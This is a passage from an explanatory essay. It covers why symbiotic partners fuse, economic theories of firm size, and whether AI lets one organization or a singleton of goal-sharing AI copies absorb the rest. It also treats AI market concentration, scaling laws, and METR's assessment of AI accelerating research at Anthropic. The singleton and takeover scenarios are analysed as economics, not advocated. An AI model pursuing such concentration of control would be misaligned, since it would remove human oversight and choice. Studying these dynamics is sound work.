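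This is good evidence that the two flows are linked, but it doesn't demonstrate partner choice, because each root had only one fungal strain available. Choice may not be necessary for the partnership to last. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) leaves partner choice out of its model and still obtains stable cooperation, which it attributes to each partner's success affecting the other's.

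The dispute is therefore about what keeps the exchange going. If plants give away carbon they have little use for, they lose little by cooperating, and the exchange needs less enforcement than it would under a market model. Either way, plants and fungi both benefit while remaining separate organisms.

### Microbes that exchange nutrients

Bacteria also exchange nutrients, such as the amino acids they need to grow. *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* (Tasoff, Mee and Wang, 2015) models two species that each turn sugar into two essential nutrients and export part of what they make. In the model, exchange can benefit both species only if one has a comparative advantage.

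In one version, the first species could turn a unit of sugar into either 100 units of nutrient A or 1 unit of nutrient B, and the second species had the opposite abilities. When each species lost the ability to make the nutrient it made badly, the community's fastest stable growth rate rose by about 30 percent. The loss speeds growth because a cell that can make both nutrients will spend some sugar on the one it makes badly if that helps the cell grow, even though the community would grow faster if the cell specialized. Tasoff and colleagues think such losses could evolve where selection between groups is strong.

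They also worked with two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One couldn't make the amino acid phenylalanine and the other couldn't make arginine, so neither could grow alone on a simple sugar medium, but they could grow together. Increasing the first strain's export of arginine made the whole culture grow faster up to a point, but further increases slowed it. The exporter's share of the population fell as its exports rose. A small increase in exports lowered its share after 24 hours from 73 to 59 percent but raised its numbers from 140 million to 380 million cells.

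This kind of trade is easy to exploit. In the model, a mutant that exports nothing but otherwise matches a trading species can invade. The risk probably depends on how nutrients travel between cells. *Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade* describes some bacteria that pass nutrients to particular partners through tiny tubes and others that release them into the surroundings, where any cell can take them.

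### Why some partners fused

The table compares partnerships that fused, or nearly did, with others that remained separate.

| Partners | Passed from parent to offspring | Choice of partner | Who can't live without the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria and their host cells | yes | none | both, with rare exceptions |
| Cicadas and the bacteria that feed them | yes | almost none | both |
| Plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi | no | several partners on each side | the fungi |
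| Legumes and rhizobia | no | plants can favor better strains | neither |
| Giant tubeworms and the bacteria that feed them | no | new bacteria each generation | the worms |

Inheritance matters because it ties the partners' reproduction together. Suppose all the bacteria in an insect belong to a single strain, and a mutation lets the strain take more food and multiply twice as fast but reduces the insect's offspring from ten to six. If the bacteria pass only from parent to offspring, the mutant strain reaches six new hosts instead of ten. If they spread through the soil, twice as many bacteria leave the insect and can infect new hosts. Inheritance also keeps the same lineages together for many generations, so each can adapt to the other and lose genes it no longer needs.

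*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hosts depend more on bacteria they inherit, using experiments that compared hosts' fitness with and without their bacteria. The experiments covered 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and worms. Losing inherited bacteria reduced fitness by an average of 52 percent, compared with 21 percent for bacteria acquired from the environment. Among bacteria that provide nutrition, the figures were 61 and 19 percent.

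Inherited bacteria also had smaller genomes, which fits the idea that they lose genes they no longer need. Among the 54 partnerships with an estimated age, dependence was not significantly greater in older ones, so time alone doesn't seem to produce it.

In the comparison's main analyses, the credible intervals for the effect of inheritance are wide enough to include zero. The study is also correlational, so dependence could favor inheritance rather than result from it, since a host that badly needs its bacteria has more to gain from passing them on reliably. And a large drop in fitness when a host loses its bacteria doesn't show that it originally gained much from them, as with the amoebas that came to need their former parasites.

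A species can also lose its alternatives to trade because its partner restricts them. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) models a trader that hampers its partner's ability to get a resource directly. The partner then values the trader's goods more and accepts worse terms. This can preserve cooperation that would otherwise collapse, and it can leave the restricted partner better or worse off. A species may therefore lose its independence without merging with its partner or benefiting from the loss.

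These cases suggest that partners cooperate because of the size of the gain, while shared reproduction and the loss of alternatives help explain why some become one individual. Mycorrhizal fungi provide much of what plants need, yet the two have remained separate through 400 million years of exchange. Cicadas and their bacteria also exchange nutrients, but the bacteria reproduce with the insect and cannot live anywhere else.

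Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi complicate this distinction because they have lost their independence without fusing. Plants are their only source of carbon, but the fungi can still connect to a different plant, so fusion seems to depend on having no alternative to one particular partner.

Even mutual dependence may not be enough to fuse two species without shared reproduction. Some ants that defend acacia trees can no longer digest sucrose and depend on the trees' special nectar, while the trees have lost the chemical defenses that other acacias have in their leaves, yet the ants and trees remain separate species. Inheriting a partner isn't enough either. Aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their offspring, but removing it causes them no appreciable harm. Dependence can also vary within a single kind of partnership. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) found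 in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* that some pairings of the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* with *Chlorella* algae were optional and others mutually dependent.

The kind of benefit may also matter. Fisher and colleagues found that losing inherited bacteria that provide nutrition reduced hosts' fitness three times as much as losing inherited bacteria that provide defense. Hosts need nutrients in every generation but need defense only when enemies are present, so a steady benefit may give them more opportunity to become dependent. Some of the difference could come from the experiments, though, because a test with unnaturally few predators or parasites would understate the value of defensive bacteria.

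## Why organizations stop growing, and whether AI removes the limit

People also have to choose whether to join one organization or trade with each other. A bakery can buy flour from a mill, or it can buy the mill and tell the miller what to grind. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why managers direct some work inside firms while prices coordinate the rest.

If prices coordinate production well, nobody should need firms, because each worker could buy materials from one person and sell the result to the next. The Lancashire cotton industry came close to this, since a weaver could rent a workplace and power, and get looms and yarn on credit. In most firms, though, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department offers more money.

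Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each deal. An employment contract replaces many of these deals with one. The worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later, which helps when nobody can foresee what work the firm will need.

Coase rejected the idea that firms exist because of the division of labor. Specialists need coordination, but prices can already provide it. Explaining why people join a firm therefore requires a reason why a manager can coordinate specialists more cheaply than a market can.

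Coase then asked the opposite question: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He answered that managing becomes more expensive as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. These costs rise faster if the firm's activities are far apart or very different, or if prices change often. A firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

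Suppose each market deal costs $100 to arrange, while inside the firm the first transaction costs $1 to organize, the second $2, and so on. The firm will grow to 100 transactions. An invention that halves only the internal costs will double the firm's size to 200 transactions, and one that halves both costs will leave it at 100. If the invention halves the internal costs but cuts the cost of a market deal to $25, the firm will shrink to 50. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which helps managers run distant branches and buyers deal with distant suppliers.

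### Dependence between partners

Some transactions are much harder to leave to a market than others. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) attributes much of the difference to asset specificity, which is high when an investment would lose much of its value in any other use. For example, many suppliers might compete to make a part for a new car. Once the winner has built machinery that fits only that car, it and the carmaker depend on each other, because the supplier has no other customer for the part and the carmaker has no other supplier ready.

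No contract can cover everything that might happen. If demand collapses or the design has to change, a buyer and supplier that depend on each other can each use that dependence to demand better terms. A common owner can settle the matter by giving an order. This advantage is small for standard goods because either side can go elsewhere. A separate supplier also has a stronger incentive to work efficiently, since it keeps its own profits.

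Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a company with a 30-year contract to run a city's water system. The company has little reason to maintain the pipes in the last years if it doubts that the government will renew the contract, but it can let the service get worse if it is sure of renewal. Having companies compete for the original contract doesn't solve either problem.

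This theory has a good record. Williamson cites reviews that counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and found them broadly supportive.

Dependence explains why firms buy some of their suppliers, but not why they don't buy all of them. A large firm could buy a small one and run it as before, intervening only when that would bring a net gain. The combined firm would never do worse than the two separate firms and would sometimes do better. Repeating such purchases would eventually put the whole economy into one firm.

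Williamson answers that the plan depends on promises nobody can enforce. The new owner promises to let the acquired business keep its profits, to intervene only when it helps, and to share the gains honestly. The managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own. But the owner controls the accounts and can move profits elsewhere, and neglect of the equipment may take years to show. Larger firms also give people more opportunity for office politics.

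### A model of the best size

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994; first appeared in 1992) argues that in modern economies, the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialization before the size of the market does. Adam Smith thought market size was the limit, since a village may not have enough customers to support a specialist.

Most pediatricians in a city, for instance, don't specialize in particular diseases, although they would learn more about a disease if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists to get adequate care. Doctors do specialize in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to treat, such as childhood cancer.

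In Becker and Murphy's model, as a team grows, each member does a smaller set of tasks and becomes better at them. Coordination costs per member also grow. In a larger team, each person gets a smaller share of the output and so has more reason to shirk, and more specialists can hold up the work or pass on misleading information. The best team size is where the benefit of one more member equals the added cost.

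A simple version with invented numbers is

output per member = *n*^0.3 − *kn*

The first term is the gain from specialization, and *k* sets the cost of coordination. Output per member is highest when

*n* = (0.3/*k*)^(1/0.7)

| Coordination cost *k* | Best size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 129 | 3.0 |
| 0.005 | 347 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 3,460 | 8.1 |
| 0.0001 | 92,750 | 21.6 |

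Reducing coordination overhead tenfold makes the best team about 27 times larger, but the best size remains finite as long as *k* is above zero. When *k* is 0.01, a team of 1,000 would be far too large, because each member would produce only 7.9 units and use 10 on coordination.

At the best size, coordination takes 30 percent of what the members produce, however small *k* is. When coordination gets easier, the team grows until it takes that share again. A large organization that devotes much of its output to meetings and supervision may therefore be the right size.

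A greater gain from specialization has a similar effect. Doubling the first term raises the best size from 129 to 347, just as halving *k* does. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialization increases as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15 percent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American doctors when Becker and Murphy wrote.

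The conclusion that the best size is finite depends on assuming that cost per member rises in proportion to *n*. If it rose only as *n*^0.2, the gain from specialization would eventually outgrow it, and no finite size would be best. Whether AI removes the limit therefore depends on how fast costs rise with size as well as how low they are.

The model also does not specify who employs the team. Becker and Murphy count everyone who contributes to a product, so a company that supplies doors to General Motors belongs to the team that makes the cars. A team of 3,460 could be one firm or a hundred firms that trade with each other.

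### The case that AI removes the limit

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies this reasoning to AI, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Human organizations lose some of the benefits of size to bureaucracy, conflicts of interest and leaked secrets. Bostrom argued that an AI system might avoid some of the disadvantages of size, including many of these losses, because its parts need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. For example, it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

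According to Dai, companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Copies of one AGI that share the same loyalty would avoid most of these costs, so Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why they shouldn't control everything.

Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about whole brain emulations, software copies of human minds. As Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* summarizes it, coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and emulations could easily share values. Dai points out that giving each task to an emulation of the person best at it would fill the organization with copies of different people, who have different values. Copies of one AGI could probably learn different jobs and keep the same values.

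The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that differing values aren't the only source of coordination costs. In Shah's experience, large companies had trouble coordinating because their plans were too big and complicated for any employee to understand. Copies of an AI might have the same trouble.

In the model, the effect of removing conflicts of interest depends on how much of the cost they cause. Suppose *k* is 0.01 for a human organization, which makes its best size 129. Removing the conflicts raises the best size to 3,460 if they cause nine-tenths of the cost, but only to 347 if they cause half.

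Dai replied that not everyone in a company needs to understand the whole plan. Each division could operate like a separate firm, while a central office looked for the few cases where coordinating them would be worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson had described this arrangement, and it closely resembles the plan Williamson thought would fail among people. Divisions with the same goals would have no reason to hide profits or neglect equipment, so they wouldn't need enforceable promises. If AI systems can really share goals, one of the main explanations for why firms stay small doesn't apply to them.

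But competition between separate firms also provides information. Shah pointed out that if a division is the only producer of its kind, the central office can't tell from the division's accounts whether another producer would do better. Shah thought this effect was probably small and came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had said that even agents with identical values may coordinate poorly.

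### Local knowledge and central control

Another traditional argument against very large organizations draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that a central planner could never collect everything people know about their own circumstances, such as which truck is about to make a trip half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this objection because it can record much of that knowledge and process far more of it at once.

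The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. A manager who owns the café can keep using that knowledge if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to acquire it. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them and has more reason to invest in doing so.

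Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the value of additional effort. Let α be the share of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only when joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can still be better below this level.

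The result reverses if only the local manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters then can't run a café without its manager, and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this for many businesses by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

They then add a limit on how much headquarters can process. If it can coordinate only *K* of *N* cafés, and the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

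λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle all of them. The model therefore predicts that greater processing capacity leads to larger firms and less independence for local managers.

The model assumes that local managers can't form a partnership with each other unless headquarters is part of it, which limits what we can learn from it about trade. It excludes, for example, two café owners arranging to share a delivery van, although such deals might make central ownership unnecessary.

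The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review fits their prediction, though most of it concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and had central managers decide what each one stocked. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent.

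Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, found signs that information technology causes firms to grow, partly because a large firm can repeat a good procedure at many sites. The effect was larger for sales than for employment. But a firm can sell more without doing more of the work itself. For example, a retailer can double its sales while hiring other companies to deliver the goods. These figures are therefore better evidence that successful firms get bigger than that firms bring work in-house instead of buying it from other companies.

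### The case that AI makes trade cheaper

AI may lower the cost of using markets as well. According to *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), markets are expensive to use because people have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep to them. AI agents may be able to do all of this very cheaply. A firm could then ask a thousand suppliers for quotes, negotiate with many of them at once and keep negotiating for months. Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy.

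In Coase's terms, AI would then be like the telephone and could make firms larger or smaller. Cheaper contracts could also let Becker and Murphy's teams grow while each firm within them shrank.

However, cheap agents create new costs. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive more applications than they can judge well. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare to thwart buyers' agents. One person may also pose as many customers. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

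Easier searching and bargaining also help less when partners already depend on each other. A carmaker that can compare a thousand suppliers in a minute still depends on the one with the right machinery. AI could help by writing contracts that cover more possibilities, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete, partly because the machines create new situations.

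AI could make suppliers and customers less dependent on each other if suppliers can easily adapt their systems to new customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes general-purpose models that need little additional training for each new task. A supplier that uses such a model loses less when a customer leaves. But an AI that has spent years learning one company's operations may be as hard to replace as an experienced employee.

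AI can also move knowledge away from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that a restaurant chain's headquarters often has the expertise in marketing and supply, while the local restaurant follows a manual. An independent restaurant with a good AI could forecast demand and manage its stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it.

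Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outward from the center, but they think central control will still prevail where local decisions strongly affect one another. Both sides mention the possibility of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Such a company would have large sales but a tiny payroll, so a firm's size may come to depend on which of the two is measured.

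### Changing conditions and the limits of planning

A central system also has to keep its knowledge up to date. If headquarters has only a record of how a café works today, it won't know that a road closure will halve the café's customers tomorrow. Rare events are especially difficult because there is little data about them. Sometimes there isn't time to consult the center. A rover on Mars, for example, must act alone because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

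Williamson argues that markets are better suited to changes each party can handle alone, usually by watching prices, while central direction is better suited to changes that several parties must handle together. Each café can adjust its own menu when the price of coffee rises, but cafés that share an oven need a common plan when it breaks. Coase, who thought that frequent price changes make firms more expensive to run, was concerned mainly with the first kind of change.

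Greater computing power helps a planner only if it grows faster than the planning problem. A headquarters that coordinates 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units whose decisions might conflict, and one with 10,000 units has about 50 million. Many of these pairs may not matter, and a central hub needs far fewer communication links than a system in which every unit is linked to every other. But the units will be using AI too, and if it lets headquarters process ten times as many decisions and also causes the units to make ten times as many, the ratio of *N* to *K* in the café model doesn't change.

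Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge these limits but expect them to affect a shrinking part of the economy as machines get faster. They also concede that local control may do better during periods of rapid change. Powerful AI would probably bring such a period, so control could become less centralized at first even if their long-run prediction is right.

### From large organizations to a single one

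Even if AI lets organizations grow without limit, one of them won't necessarily absorb the rest. If several countries have equally good AI, each can put its whole economy under one system and get the same gains, which would result in several giant agents. On this view, economies of scale lead to dominance only if one side also has much more capable AI, and then the dominance is mostly due to the gap in capability.

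However, a large difference in size might have a similar effect. When *k* is zero in the model, an economy with ten times as many AI workers produces about twice as much per worker, or about twenty times as much in total. A country that started with more computer chips could pull ahead even with the same software. If *k* is above zero, this advantage eventually runs out.

Less efficient countries also don't go out of business the way less efficient firms do. When Shah asked what would force countries to adopt the most efficient arrangement, Dai answered that countries that refused would fall behind in resources and bargaining power and might face military pressure. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about using theory to predict the future.

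Governments also influence how large firms become. Competition law can prevent efficient mergers, although Dai suspects it might not stop monopolies in different industries from merging. But Coase noted that a sales tax encourages firms to grow, because it applies when one firm buys from another but not when a firm supplies itself.

At the largest scale, the disadvantages of size may return as added bureaucracy. Bostrom writes that some kinds of singleton would need additional layers of bureaucracy, and that this burden could be larger or smaller than the gains from coordination, depending on the singleton's technology and structure. A bureaucracy of AI systems with the same goals would avoid much of the conflict found in human bureaucracies, but it would still have to move information between its parts and decide what to do with it.

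## Training costs and returns to computing power

One organization is more likely to absorb the rest if its AI is much more capable than theirs, so it matters how AI developers gain a lead and how quickly they lose it. Three different effects could favor the largest developer, and people call all of them "scale":

- A developer pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over all its users.
- A model trained with more computing power performs better.
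- Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

Spreading the cost of training over more users makes a model cheaper to supply but doesn't improve its capabilities. More computing power can make the model more capable, though each improvement takes more computing power than the last. If models help with AI research, progress could speed up.

### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve all of it at a lower total cost than several could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second network of pipes under the same streets would add construction costs without delivering more water.

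In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Training is by far the largest cost, and when several companies train models to do the same job, each pays it.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs $2 to serve. The table shows the average cost of a task.

| Tasks in the market | One supplier | Four equal suppliers |
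|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 100 billion | $2.01 | $2.04 |

In the smaller market, each of the four suppliers serves 250 million tasks, so training adds $4 to the cost of each task, compared with 4 cents in the larger market. A single supplier is still cheaper in the larger market, but only by 1.5 percent, and without rivals it could easily raise its price by more than the 3 cents it saves per task.

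A large market therefore weakens the cost argument for a single supplier unless training budgets grow with it. If each supplier in the larger market spends $100 billion on training, the averages return to $3 and $6. Developers have reason to spend more because a better model attracts customers, and growing revenue helps them pay for it. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

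Competition could also drive some suppliers out. If four companies sell nearly identical models, each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price is close to $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At that price, no company earns back what it spent on training.

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices for the leading models barely covered the cost of running them, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

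### Diminishing returns to computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power for training, a pattern known as a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the version

loss = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

where *C* is the number of calculations in training. The 1.7 is error that no amount of computing power removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is avoidable error, and it follows a power law, which means that multiplying *C* by a given factor always multiplies the avoidable error by the same factor. For a tenfold increase in *C*, that factor is 10^−0.155, or about 0.70.

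| Computing power | Avoidable error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 24 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power removes 30 points of error, while the fourth removes only 10 points and takes a thousand times as much additional computing power. Each halving of the avoidable error requires multiplying computing power by about 90.

Companies have kept investing despite diminishing returns, partly because the gains are predictable. According to *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Korinek gave in November 2024, the effective computing power used for training was growing tenfold each year.

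A small reduction in error can also be worth a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains this with tasks in which every step must succeed. A model that fails at 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate raises this to 138 steps. Returns still diminish, because doubling the length of the task takes about 90 times the computing power. But a customer might pay far more than twice as much for a model that can finish a whole job unaided.

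A lead of any size can be valuable if only the best model is rewarded. A government might give an entire contract to whichever model scores highest, even if the runner-up is almost as good.

### Whether followers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues used the power law to work out how far a developer with a fixed budget would fall behind. In their model, the follower always has $1,000 to spend on training, while the leader starts with the same amount but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, and better algorithms make that power 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

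With avoidable error set to 100 at the start, these assumptions give the following figures:

| Years | Follower's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 44 | 21 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The gap between the leader and the follower is widest after a little more than three years. By the tenth year, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is less than half its maximum because the leader has little avoidable error left to remove.

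People who only want to use a good model may catch up even sooner. If the cost of running models falls tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such a model corresponds to about 100 times the training computation.

Their evidence was sparse. The best models within a fixed price range had been catching up with the best models overall, which fits the prediction about users. When they instead compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models overall seemed constant or growing.

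The model also assumes that both developers are training AI to predict the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for AI that learns by trial and error or from data it generates itself, since such AI may acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier study, later showed that the answer depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, the gap always closes eventually because both models approach the maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap can last forever or keep growing.

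The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on another. If the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the avoidable error in the table, the leader can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can in the third year and about seven times as long in the tenth. Over the same period, the gap in error falls from 24 points to 10.

The relevant measure depends on how the AI is used. An ordinary smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a person who wants a stronger opponent than any human gains nothing from a supercomputer. But a company that wants AI to run a research project for months may keep benefiting as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks.

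### Distillation and open weights

Followers can also save money through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The stronger model answers many questions, and the weaker one is trained on the answers. Learning from good answers usually takes less computation than discovering how to produce them, so the follower gets part of the benefit of the leader's training without paying for all of it. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an openly available model trained on the outputs of a closed model.

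Open weights help even more, because anyone can download the finished model and run or adapt it. Meta released its Llama models this way. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta made its money from advertising, so giving the models away cost it little revenue, and it had started too late to compete at the frontier.

In the $1 billion training example, a company that downloads a free model can serve tasks for $2 each. A single supplier that trained its own model must charge at least $3 in the smaller market to cover its costs. If the free model is nearly as good, the supplier may be unable to charge that much, even though using one supplier would be the cheapest way to produce a new model.

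Both methods require the leader or another developer to make a model available, so nobody can distill a model that its developer keeps entirely for internal use. Fogelson and colleagues find that if leaders keep their algorithms and data secret, followers improve more slowly because they no longer benefit from all the technical progress. Followers can still catch up on measures with a maximum as long as some progress is shared.

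### The market in late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models, while Chinese developers make the best models with open weights. Developers usually keep training costs secret, but Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Today's leading models probably cost far more. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. That money also pays for the machines that serve customers, so training costs may have grown faster or slower.

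The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, the lag averaged three months in an estimate from October 2025 and four months in an estimate for early 2026.

Other measures show longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months. A comparison across 17 tests, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers had tuned their models to the tests they could see.

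A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60 (yaroslavvb 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress at Anthropic looks faster once its internal models are included. The leading companies may therefore be further ahead than they appear.

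### When AI speeds up AI research

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this possibility at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its researchers reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two.

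METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

METR estimated that progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analyzed the tests. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. It's unclear whether the speedup extends to messier work, where success is harder to grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because the evidence could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

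Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work that researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers mainly improve algorithms, while overall ability also depends on training computation. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model,

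speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Employees informally report a factor of about 12.

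In this model, doubling both labor and experimental computing power doubles the speed of progress, so returns to those two inputs are constant. Returns can become increasing when the resulting AI supplies more labor for the next round of research, because a developer that buys twice as many chips then also gets better AI researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether this extra labor grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

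AI may deserve less of the credit than METR estimated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this increase separately, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. One version of the argument uses the formula

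software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

A tenfold increase in labor alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast if computing power also increases tenfold. If Tadepalli is right, a follower with equally good AI but far fewer chips would benefit much less from it.

### Whether faster research widens leads

Vipra and Korinek expected that models able to improve themselves would make early leads last longer, but only for companies that also invested much more in research, production and marketing.

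When progress accelerates, a follower can fall further behind in ability while its delay stays the same. Suppose every developer that reaches a certain level gains 10 points of ability in the next year, 20 in the year after and 40 in the third. A follower that starts six months later stays six months behind throughout, but the gap in ability grows from about 5 points during the leader's first year to about 10 in the second and 20 in the third. This could matter a great deal if ability can be turned into money or military power.

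The delay itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more chips for experiments or a powerful research model that the leader uses but doesn't sell. The delay can also shrink, because a follower can copy published discoveries, distill the leader's products and use open models in its own research.

The evidence so far doesn't show one developer pulling away from the rest. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings can't show whether OpenAI or Google is accelerating just as quickly. The estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included, which may mean that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models grew by only one month, and that increase could have other causes.

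Outsiders may also learn late that a lead is growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### One supplier can serve many agents

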